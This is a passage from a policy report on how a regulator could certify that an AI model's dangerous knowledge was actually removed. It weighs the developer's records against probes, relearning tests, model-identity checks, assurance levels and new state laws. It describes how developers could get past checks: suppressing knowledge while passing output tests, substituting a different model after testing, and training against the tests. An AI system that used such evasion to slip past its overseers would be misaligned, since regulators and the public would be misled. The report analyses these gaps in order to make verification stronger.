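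It also matters much less for dangerous knowledge than for unlawful data. Two models with identical weights are equally dangerous, whatever documents their developers trained them on. A regulator who fears a biological weapon doesn't need to settle the training history if there is another way to find out what the model can do. Someone whose medical records a company took without permission has to rely on the history. Even then, Thudi and colleagues' conclusion doesn't support accepting Larkfield's file as it stands, because they call for process evidence that somebody outside the company can check.

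## What can a certifier learn by testing the model itself?

Larkfield's regulator can test the model itself instead of relying on the company's file. It can question the model, look at what happens inside it, or train a copy and see whether the knowledge returns. Each test needs more access than the one before, and more access generally gives a better chance of finding suppressed knowledge.

| What the certifier can use | Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
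|---|---|---|---|
| An interface that returns answers | Ask questions | Knowledge the model still shows | Suppressed knowledge |
| The model's internal activity | Search it for the removed answers | Some suppressed knowledge | Anything the search method can't read |
| The weights | Train a copy on related material | Knowledge that returns quickly | Knowledge that needs longer or different training to return |
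| The developer's whole procedure | Repeat the training and unlearning many times | A method that leaves traces of the data | Faults in the particular model delivered |

### Three hundred questions and no answers

Suppose the certifier draws 300 questions at random from a large pool on dangerous biology, asks each once, and the model answers none. If the model answered 1 percent of questions in the pool, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The certifier can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model answers fewer than about 1 percent of the pool. When the model answers none, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions asked, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions.

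A rate just below 1 percent may still be too high. At 0.9 percent, someone who asked 500 questions would get four or five answers. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the pool. If the pool contains short factual questions in English, the result does not show how the model would respond to questions in other languages or requests for help with a failed experiment.

The questions should require written answers. On 300 four-option questions, a model without the removed knowledge would get about 75 right by chance, so a score of zero would suggest that the model still contained that knowledge.

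A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question on the tenth attempt after failing nine times. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 20 invented authors from TOFU, the benchmark described in section 7. After unlearning with RMU, the model's leakage score was 17.4 out of 100 with one answer per question and 96.7 with 64. The original model scored 26.7 and 84.3. A certifier worried about persistent users should therefore ask each question many times and count it as answered if any attempt succeeds.

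Even if the model failed to answer 30,000 questions, the knowledge could still be suppressed rather than removed, because the questions test the model only in its current state. A provider can also remove nothing and still pass checks that look only at outputs, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) demonstrated with image classifiers.

### Looking for answers inside the model

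A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of a language model produces. The model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a table of weights to give every possible next word a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If there were only two possible words, scores of 2 and 1 would give the first a probability of 73 percent, and so would scores of 7 and 6.

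A hidden state can therefore contain information that never affects the output. If moving the hidden state in some direction raises every word's score equally, the probabilities stay the same. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Let ε be the most that a step of length one in that direction changes any score, apart from the shift common to all of them. Then

information about the removed content in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ),

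where μ is the average position along that direction for each piece of content and Var(μ) is its variance. As ε approaches zero, so does this limit, but the information in the hidden state need not shrink at all. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about random noise and shows only that this can happen.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether unlearned models still hold the answers that unlearning was meant to remove. They trained a small decoder (a probe) to read those answers from the hidden states of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 80 percent of the questions for training and the rest for testing. One question asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probe recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end of each model.

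Test results depend on the type of probe. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, RMU seemed to have removed more knowledge than two rival methods, with a lower score of 31.2 percent against 41.6 and 42.5. But it leaked substantially more than they did when the probe produced written answers. A model can fail a multiple-choice question because of a small change in how it ranks the four options, even if most of the knowledge is still there. A better probe might therefore find knowledge that a simple one missed.

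A probe can also overestimate how much knowledge remains in the model, because the probe was trained on most of the removed material. The certifier needs to know what result the same test would give on a model that never had the knowledge.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, made that comparison with a different internal test, which needs no trained probe. They asked questions that alluded to a removed TOFU author without giving the name. They then translated hidden states from the middle and later layers into words, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten best-supported words. They counted only questions where the model did not give the name in its answer. If A is the share of those questions on which the name turned up inside the model, the score is

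(A for the unlearned model − A for a never-trained model) / (A for the original model − A for a never-trained model).

A score of 0 means the name is no easier to find than in a model never trained on text about the author, and 1 means it is as easy to find as before unlearning. Across 398 publicly available unlearned models, the median score was 0.69, and in 85 percent of them the names were easier to find than in the never-trained model. The median was 0 for models unlearned with a method called NPO, but 1 for models unlearned with a method that trains them to reply "I don't know".

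The score also helped predict recovery when someone retrained a model on some of the removed authors and asked about others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more (0.35). But the correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18 among models that had passed an ordinary forgetting test, which are the ones a developer would submit for certification. The score might help a regulator compare two models, but it was no better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return, so the regulator could not use it to assure a particular person that their data was gone.

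Results from different internal tests are hard to compare. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that earlier tests could detect leftover knowledge, but none provided a standard score. Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of a model with those from another to find out which affect the answer. Song and colleagues found that their results broadly agreed with a score based on activation patching.

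### Comparing the model before and after removal

A certifier can also check whether the unlearning changed the right part of the model. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that runs the original and unlearned models on the same inputs and compares their hidden states. The method doesn't require access to the weights.

For each removed image, the method measures four things:

- whether different units in the network become active,
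- how far the hidden state has moved,
- whether the image still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference images, and
- whether it still sits close to images of its own class.

The method makes the same measurements on an equal number of images that the developer was supposed to keep, because any further training moves hidden states a little. It then shuffles the labels "removed" and "kept" many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. The removal passes if at least two of the four measures are clearly higher for the removed images.

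The researchers tested it on three sets of images, including one of faces, using small image classifiers. Averaged over six unlearning methods, it correctly accepted 98.9 percent of removals of a whole class and 94.9 percent of removals of individual images. It also rejected more than 99 percent of the submissions designed to deceive output checks. In one experiment, leaving out the comparison with kept images lowered its accuracy from 99.1 to 84.2 percent for classes and from 95.7 to 77.4 percent for individual images.

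Incomplete removal was harder to detect. When the developer left out only three-quarters of the data it was asked to remove, the method still accepted 84 percent of the class removals and 65 percent of the others. A certifier could treat acceptance as evidence of substantial unlearning, but not of complete unlearning.

These figures do not carry over to language models. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, so "close to its own class" has a clear meaning. A fact about biology has no such class, and a language model may have learned it from thousands of documents. Zhou and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. Their method also cannot check a model whose developer filtered the data before training, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

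### Retraining a copy

A relearning test checks for suppression more directly, by trying to bring the knowledge back. Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose other results are in section 7, tested models that had unlearned a set of news articles. Unlearning with NPO lowered a model's score for reproducing the articles from 56.3 out of 100 to 0.3. Brief retraining on a small part of the removed material raised it to 41.5. A certifier who only asked the unlearned model to continue the articles, without retraining it, would have found almost nothing.

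But some of that increase may be new learning. With another method, SimNPO, the score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, well above the original model's, so the retraining must have taught the model something. To correct for this, Song and colleagues gave a never-trained model the same retraining and subtracted whatever it learned. They also asked about authors who were not in the retraining material.

A negative result applies only to the retraining that the certifier tried. If the removed knowledge does not return after 100 steps of training on biology abstracts, the certifier should state those conditions in the certificate, because 10,000 steps on laboratory manuals might restore it.

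With still more access, a certifier can test the unlearning procedure itself, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues did in the audit described in section 7. For four methods without a valid guarantee, they repeatedly trained an image classifier, applied unlearning, and guessed whether each of 3,000 images had been in the training data. They used 50 runs to calibrate their guesses and ten more to score them.

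The audit was particularly useful for one method whose proof requires a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have. It showed that ε was at least 142.5, and even an ε of 50 would make a guarantee worthless. A certifier who checked only that the developer had a proof and followed the method would have missed this. But the lower bound fell to 10 when the removed images came mostly from different classes than the kept images, so a developer who chose the test data could make the method look much better.

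A good result from this audit is harder to interpret. For one certified method, the audit found a minimum ε of about zero, even at settings where ε had been proved only to be below 100,000. The method may work far better than anyone has proved, or the audit may have missed what was left. Either way, the audit tests a procedure rather than the particular model that Larkfield delivers, much as type certification covers an aircraft's design.

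### Tests that developers train against

Tests can become less reliable if developers train their models to pass them. Song and colleagues showed this by adding their own internal score to the unlearning objective. The heaviest penalty they tried improved the score, lowering it from 0.67 to 0.55, but the removal itself got worse, with the share of removed facts that came back after retraining rising from 28 to 39 percent.

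This doesn't always happen. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model against probes of its hidden states. After relearning, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing the news articles, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. (The reduction is given as 61 percent in the paper's text, but the figures in its table give 35 percent.) The certifier should therefore use at least one test that the developer did not train against.

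That is a problem for a proposal to make auditability a design goal. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that people who ask for their data to be deleted are owed evidence that it happened. Their evidence is the gap between how likely the original and unlearned models are to give an answer:

gap = average over the answer's words of [log(probability in the original model) − log(probability in the unlearned model)].

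If unlearning cuts a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.005, the gap for that word is log(0.5/0.005), or about 4.6. The study defines a method as auditable if this gap reliably separates removed data from kept data. It tested eleven methods on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and scored each on auditability, how well the model forgot the removed data, whether the model kept its other knowledge, and whether the method hid from outsiders which data had been removed. No method met all four criteria.

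Tiwary and colleagues then added a training stage that widens the gap directly and a filter that checks answers before users see them. On a set of news articles, these additions raised the average auditability score from 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

Designing models so that outsiders can check them is a good idea, but this measure would give a certifier little assurance. The provider calculates the gap itself, from two models that only it holds, and may have trained one of them to produce a large gap. A large gap also shows only that the answers have become less likely, and suppressing the knowledge without removing it would have the same effect. In the full system, the original model still produces the answers, and the unlearned model only helps to filter them. This may stop users from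 seeing the data, but it does not show that the provider has removed the data.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

The capsules Bolar submitted passed a genuine test, but they were not the product it sold. A developer could similarly submit one model for testing and release another.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the file fingerprint described in section 7 to check that their download matches the tested file. The certifier should compute and store the fingerprint itself, because one supplied by the developer is only another document, like EY's confirmations at Wirecard. The certifier also needs to control the copy it tests, unlike PharmaKinetics, which let Bolar swap the samples.

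Many commercial models run on a company's own servers, so users never receive a file to check. *AEX* (2026) cites a survey of unofficial services that claimed to provide access to well-known models. Researchers had used 17 such services in 187 papers, and almost 46 percent of the access points tested failed a check of which model was running. This suggests that even researchers can fail to notice a substitution, but because the services were unofficial, the figure doesn't show how often developers substitute models themselves.

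AEX would have providers sign a record linking each request to its answer. A signature can show who sent an answer and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest provider could still sign an answer from the wrong model.

Answers alone are weak evidence of which model produced them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that users could generally rely on against a determined provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to improve on this by having a trusted auditor use secret verification material to check the summaries of a model's reasoning that users see. The versions of Larkfield's model before and after unlearning might be harder to tell apart than two unrelated models, because the versions should behave alike on almost every question.

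*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers special hardware the most robust option. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the software and weights it has loaded. The certifier could compare the fingerprint in that statement with the fingerprint of the file it tested. The provider has to install the hardware and agree to the checks, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software. The attestation must also cover anything else that could supply the removed knowledge, such as a search tool.

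*IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider prove mathematically that it ran the claimed model on selected requests, without revealing the weights. The method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats to save or make money, and does so on at least 10 percent of requests. If each check were perfect, 30 random checks would catch such a provider about 96 percent of the time. But a company that used its original model instead of the unlearned one for one request in a thousand would escape 30 checks 97 percent of the time. It would also save little money this way, because the two models cost about the same to run.

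Even a change made in good faith can make a certificate out of date. Providers often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Song and colleagues cite research in which this alone restored much of the removed knowledge, because rounding the weights erased the small changes that unlearning had made. The certifier should therefore test the compressed version if customers will use it.

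### Secret weights and dangerous questions

Developers have good reasons not to hand over their weights, which are valuable and may contain suppressed knowledge about weapons. A certifier could instead run its tests on the developer's computers, but it would then have to trust those computers to report the results correctly, as Zhou and colleagues' method assumes they do. The certifier could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by bringing its own software and watching the tests.

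The best test questions may be hazardous. WMDP's safer questions avoid this, but a model that fails them might still answer the dangerous ones. If the certifier uses real weapons material in a relearning test and the knowledge returns, the certifier has created a dangerous model that it must secure and destroy. Keeping the questions secret helps contain the hazard and stops developers from training against them, but makes it harder for others to check the certifier's work.

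The certifier also usually lacks the baseline discussed in section 7, a model trained without the unwanted data. If Larkfield's model relearns some biology in 200 steps, the certifier can't tell without that baseline whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning quickly because of what it was allowed to keep. Larkfield could train two small models, one with the dangerous papers and one without, to show how the test results differ when the certifier knows which model saw the papers. That would be much cheaper than retraining the full model, but a larger model may learn faster from the same text, so the small models' results might not show how to interpret 200 steps of relearning in the full model.

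## How should a certifier of knowledge removal divide its effort between records and tests?

Larkfield's regulator has a file that can't show whether the removal worked, a set of tests that can miss what is left, and a limited budget. If it fears a biological weapon, it should spend most of that budget on tests that its own staff control, and enough time on the records to establish what the company tried to remove and where to test. If the concern is unlawful data, it should shift its effort towards records that outsiders can check, because no test of the finished weights can prove that a developer never used a given document.

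### A hundred models

Suppose developers submit 100 models for certification, and 10 of them still hold dangerous knowledge that their developers claim to have removed. The certifier reads the records and catches two. It certifies the other 98, and eight of those (8.2 percent) are defective.

If the certifier also runs its own test on all 98 models, and the test catches three-quarters of the defective ones, it finds six of the eight. It then certifies the other 92, of which two (2.2 percent) are defective. The table compares this with other arrangements. All the figures are invented, the fractions are averages, and the example assumes that the test never fails a sound model.

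| What the certifier relies on | Models certified | Defective models among them | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 98 | 8 | 8.2% |
| Records and the developer's own test, which misses the same 8 | 98 | 8 | 8.2% |
| Records and an independent test of a random quarter | 96.5 | 6.5 | 6.7% |
| Records and an independent test of the quarter with the most worrying records | 93.5 | 3.5 | 3.7% |
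| Records and an independent test of every remaining model | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |
| An independent test of all 100 models, without records | 92.5 | 2.5 | 2.7% |

The developer's own test adds nothing if it misses the same eight models that the records review misses. That could easily happen if the developer tests with the questions it used to guide the unlearning.

Testing a random quarter of models helps only a little, because most defective models are never tested. Sparse testing therefore has to work mainly by deterrence. A developer who knowingly submits a defective model has a one-in-four chance of being tested and, if tested, a three-in-four chance of failing, which makes the overall chance of being caught about 19 percent. If real removal costs $10 million more than suppression, the penalty must exceed about $53 million to make cheating unprofitable.

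Deterrence also works only on people who know about the defect, and Larkfield believes its removal succeeded. Suppose half of the eight developers know, and fear of the test makes all four fix their models. Testing a random quarter of the models would still leave 3.3 percent of certified models defective, which is worse than testing every model without deterring anyone.

A certifier who can run only a few tests does better by using records to choose which models to test. In the fourth row, the certifier uses them to pick a quarter of the models, which includes six of the eight defective ones. Records can help in this way when a developer is honest or careless, for instance when its list of removed topics has an obvious gap. They are a poor guide to fraud because a forged file may be tidier than an honest one, so the certifier should still choose some models at random.

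The result depends heavily on how accurate the test is. If it caught only a quarter of the defective models, testing all 98 would leave six defective models among the 96 that passed, or 6.3 percent. Questioning a model through an interface might do no better when the knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed. If a test that stopped six defective models also wrongly failed 5 percent of the 90 sound ones, four or five honest developers would lose their certificates. Such mistakes are likely when the certifier has no comparison model that was never trained on the knowledge.

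### How a model differs from an aircraft or a tablet

A certifier of knowledge removal has more reason to rely on tests than the certifiers in the earlier cases did, because every copy of a model file is identical. A test result for one copy therefore applies to all of them, whereas a drug inspector has to judge most tablets from the few that a laboratory dissolves, and the gel in PIP's implants varied from batch to batch. An airliner can be crash-tested only once, but a certifier can ruin a copy of a model by retraining it and start again with a fresh one. It can also run a hundred different relearning tests at once, each on its own copy.

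However, even tests on a hundred copies will miss remaining knowledge if nobody thinks of the question that would reveal it. Average failure rates are also less reassuring for a model than for an aircraft sensor, because a sensor fails by chance, while someone who wants a weapon will keep trying until they find wording that works.

Knowledge is also harder to define than a chemical. A laboratory can compare the gel in an implant with a sample of NuSil's gel, but there is no reference sample of "knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon". The certifier has to learn from the developer's records which topics and papers the developer counted as such knowledge, and the certifier's own experts have to judge whether that list is good enough. More testing can't replace this work, because somebody has to decide what the tests should look for.

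The defects in the other products also showed up in use, when aircraft crashed, implants ruptured, and two banks had no record of Wirecard's money. Someone who gets weapons knowledge out of a certified model has good reason to keep quiet, so the certifier can't infer much from a lack of complaints. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, either. The certifier therefore needs to test more before release than it would if it could count on hearing about defects later.

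### What the certifier should insist on

Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful late in the programme, and no rule required anyone to reassess the aircraft as a whole. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list the inadequate review of the updated software among the main causes of the crashes. They also describe an aerospace rule that would suit AI, that engineers should test at the level where a fault would arise. If a fault comes from how components work together, they have to test the assembled system. AI evaluators seldom do this. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57 percent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3 percent to the full system. A certifier should test Larkfield's model with its search tool switched on and in the compressed form that customers use.

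Reassessing everything after any change would be unworkable, because providers adjust their instructions to the model, their filters and their tools all the time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Somebody must still decide which changes are minor, and at Boeing the people running the programme made that decision. The certifier should settle this in advance, in the certificate. Further training, compression or a new source of information could trigger a full retest, while a new screen layout would not.

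Evidence should reach the certifier without passing through the developer. When EY audited Wirecard, it accepted letters about the company's money that may have come through the company itself. For a model, the certifier's staff should choose the tests, run them with their own software and record the results. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments where the company can't watch or influence the auditors' work, partly so that it can't prepare its next model for the same test.

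The certifier should also choose its own sample, unlike the laboratory in the Bolar case, which tested capsules that Bolar chose. Besides the public product, AI companies usually have copies saved during training, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. If Larkfield's staff or one large customer still use the model from before unlearning, a certificate for the public version would be accurate but would offer little assurance. The certifier needs a list of every version in use, and should then decide which to test.

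PIP made about 20,000 implants in a year when it bought none of the approved gel, so the certifier should compare the developer's records with quantities that the developer doesn't control. If Larkfield's logs show 8 million hours of chip time and the company that rents it the chips billed for 9.5 million, the other 1.5 million hours need an explanation. Larkfield may have spent them on failed experiments, or on training a model it has not declared. Brundage and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting and say it is technically hard to do well. They also say that auditors at their lower levels of assurance will probably have to take a company's word about its computing.

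Compute accounting is also better at detecting large amounts of undeclared training than small amounts. It might reveal a whole undeclared model, but restoring removed knowledge can take so little training that rounding errors would hide it. Counting documents is a more precise check on filtered data. If Larkfield started with 500 million documents and removed 42 million, it should have trained on 458 million. If the stored training set holds 470 million, 12 million documents need an explanation. The certifier should do the counting itself, because otherwise all three figures come from Larkfield.

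Finally, the certifier should give employees a safe way to report false records, because it was a former manager, Dinesh Thakur, who exposed Ranbaxy's. Brundage and colleagues also propose paying people who reveal undeclared computing, at the highest level of assurance. Protection should extend beyond an AI company's safety team, because the person who sees a log being altered may be a data engineer who doesn't work on safety.

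### What the proposed assurance levels would show

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by the evidence behind them. The table gives the main differences between the levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What an auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Questions put to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
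| 2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

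A relearning test requires permission to retrain the model, which auditors typically don't have at level 1. After a level 1 audit of Larkfield, the auditor could report that three weeks of questions had turned up no dangerous biology, but the model might still hold all of that knowledge.

At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described. This would expose a developer who had reported only its best results, but not Larkfield's honest mistake, because repeating the multiple-choice test would produce the same low score. To find suppressed knowledge, the auditor would have to use the deeper access to run tests that Larkfield had not thought of.

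The levels also tie deep access to broad coverage, since they are meant for judging a whole company. A certifier of knowledge removal needs only the weights and training data of one model for as long as the tests take, which it could get without spending several years inside the company. The exception is the search for undeclared versions, which requires a view of the whole company. A dishonest developer could frustrate that search at any level below the third.

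### What the laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue who have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each year, an outside auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls in detail. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended.

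That is an improvement, but it's still mostly process evidence. The audit section does not require anyone to test a model. The developer also writes the framework and sets the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, so the audit can better establish whether the developer followed its procedure than whether the procedure was adequate. The audit would help against a company that ignored its own rules, but an auditor could still report full compliance for an AI equivalent of the 737 MAX if the developer had followed an inadequate procedure.

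The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption seems fair to a company like Larkfield, but it means the penalty for false statements gives little protection against honest failures. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If Larkfield's model recited a published paper that the company had promised to remove, the Act might not count this as a catastrophic risk.

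Its whistleblower protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Thakur's job was to check the reliability of test data, and someone in a similar job at an AI company might not qualify.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and these apply to a developer who skips the audit. A first offender would therefore pay at most about what a level 2 audit might cost. Bad publicity may deter a large company more than the fine.

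From 2029, California will require anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" there to join a public register, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The definition covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so this law too is mainly about process evidence. Some of its rules would have helped in the earlier cases. It bars auditors from evaluating their own work, which Andersen risked doing after it took over much of Enron's internal audit. It also requires them to tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access, which would have been relevant to EY's audits of Wirecard.

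The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but the law does not set up routine back-checks like those in Gujarat. It requires the register to state that California does not endorse the listed auditors, but customers may overlook this warning, as they did with ISO 9001 certificates.

A companion law comes closer to providing evidence of outcomes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says a state agency must act by January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI model risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. According to DLA Piper (2026), federal legislators have circulated a draft bill that would make large developers hire federally licensed organisations of this kind.

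The federal government already has a process for reviewing new frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. The process is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework behind the reviews. Outsiders can't tell what evidence a review requires while the framework is secret.

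Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. A public authority can therefore examine the product itself, though it may not do so often. Davis and colleagues also cite criticism that the EU's AI Act concentrates on models and neglects the systems companies build around them. An evaluation of Larkfield's model alone would miss anything its search tool supplied.

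Neither an Illinois audit nor registration in California certifies that a model lacks particular knowledge. But if Larkfield's framework promised to remove certain biology knowledge before release, the Illinois auditor would have to consider whether the company had kept that promise. A completed unlearning run and a low test score might satisfy the auditor, unless the framework also promised a relearning test. A regulator that wants better evidence could start by persuading developers to write such tests into their frameworks, so that the yearly audit would cover them.

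### Would testing cost too much?

Suppose each test in the example of 100 models costs $1 million, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a level 2 audit. Testing all 98 models instead of a random quarter would then cost another $73.5 million and stop 4.5 more defective models, at about $16 million per additional model stopped. Illinois's definition of a catastrophic risk includes damage of more than $1 billion. If a model with hidden weapons knowledge had more than a 1.6 percent chance of contributing to damage on that scale, the extra tests would be worth their cost, even without counting deaths.

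Nobody knows that probability, and it may be far lower for a weak model. Cost is a good reason to test the most capable models first, but not to exempt the developers that Illinois regulates, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue. A small company or a university could less easily afford the test, and might need a cheaper one or a public subsidy.

### Letting auditors in

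Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or weights. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to make auditors work on site and to restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents, but a relearning test needs a copy of the model. A developer could in principle obstruct this test, which is the most useful one, by strictly enforcing the copying restriction. The certifier should agree with the developer beforehand that it may copy the model inside the secure environment and will delete the copies afterwards.

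Other industries have ways to share secrets with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, for example, it may send a "clean team" to read confidential files that its own decision-makers never see. Technical methods for protecting both sides' secrets are less developed. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware for an evaluation, but it covered only small systems that were not in public use. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Larkfield would then get no certificate if it refused a relearning test without a good reason, however good its file looked.

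Few people can do this work now. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to narrow the choice of auditors considerably, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Teams that combine the two would help, and Illinois developers have until 2028 to find them. The shortage is also a reason to spend specialists' time on tests. An accountant can check whether the document counts add up and the logs are complete, but deciding which retraining might bring back suppressed knowledge takes a specialist.

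### Auditors who depend on the developer

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at level 3 but would accept safeguards such as auditors having a range of clients at level 2.

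Supporters of the Illinois approach can reply that there is only modest evidence for changing who pays, so it should be combined with back-checks like those in Gujarat. Back-checks should work better for models than for factories, because a factory's pollution can change between two visits, while a second team can test an identical copy of Larkfield's model under the same conditions. If the two teams' results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one team has made a mistake or misreported what it found.

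According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois can also charge large developers fees to split the cost of administering the Act among them. Legislators could extend those fees to pay for state-assigned auditors and a second team to repeat a random share of the auditors' tests.
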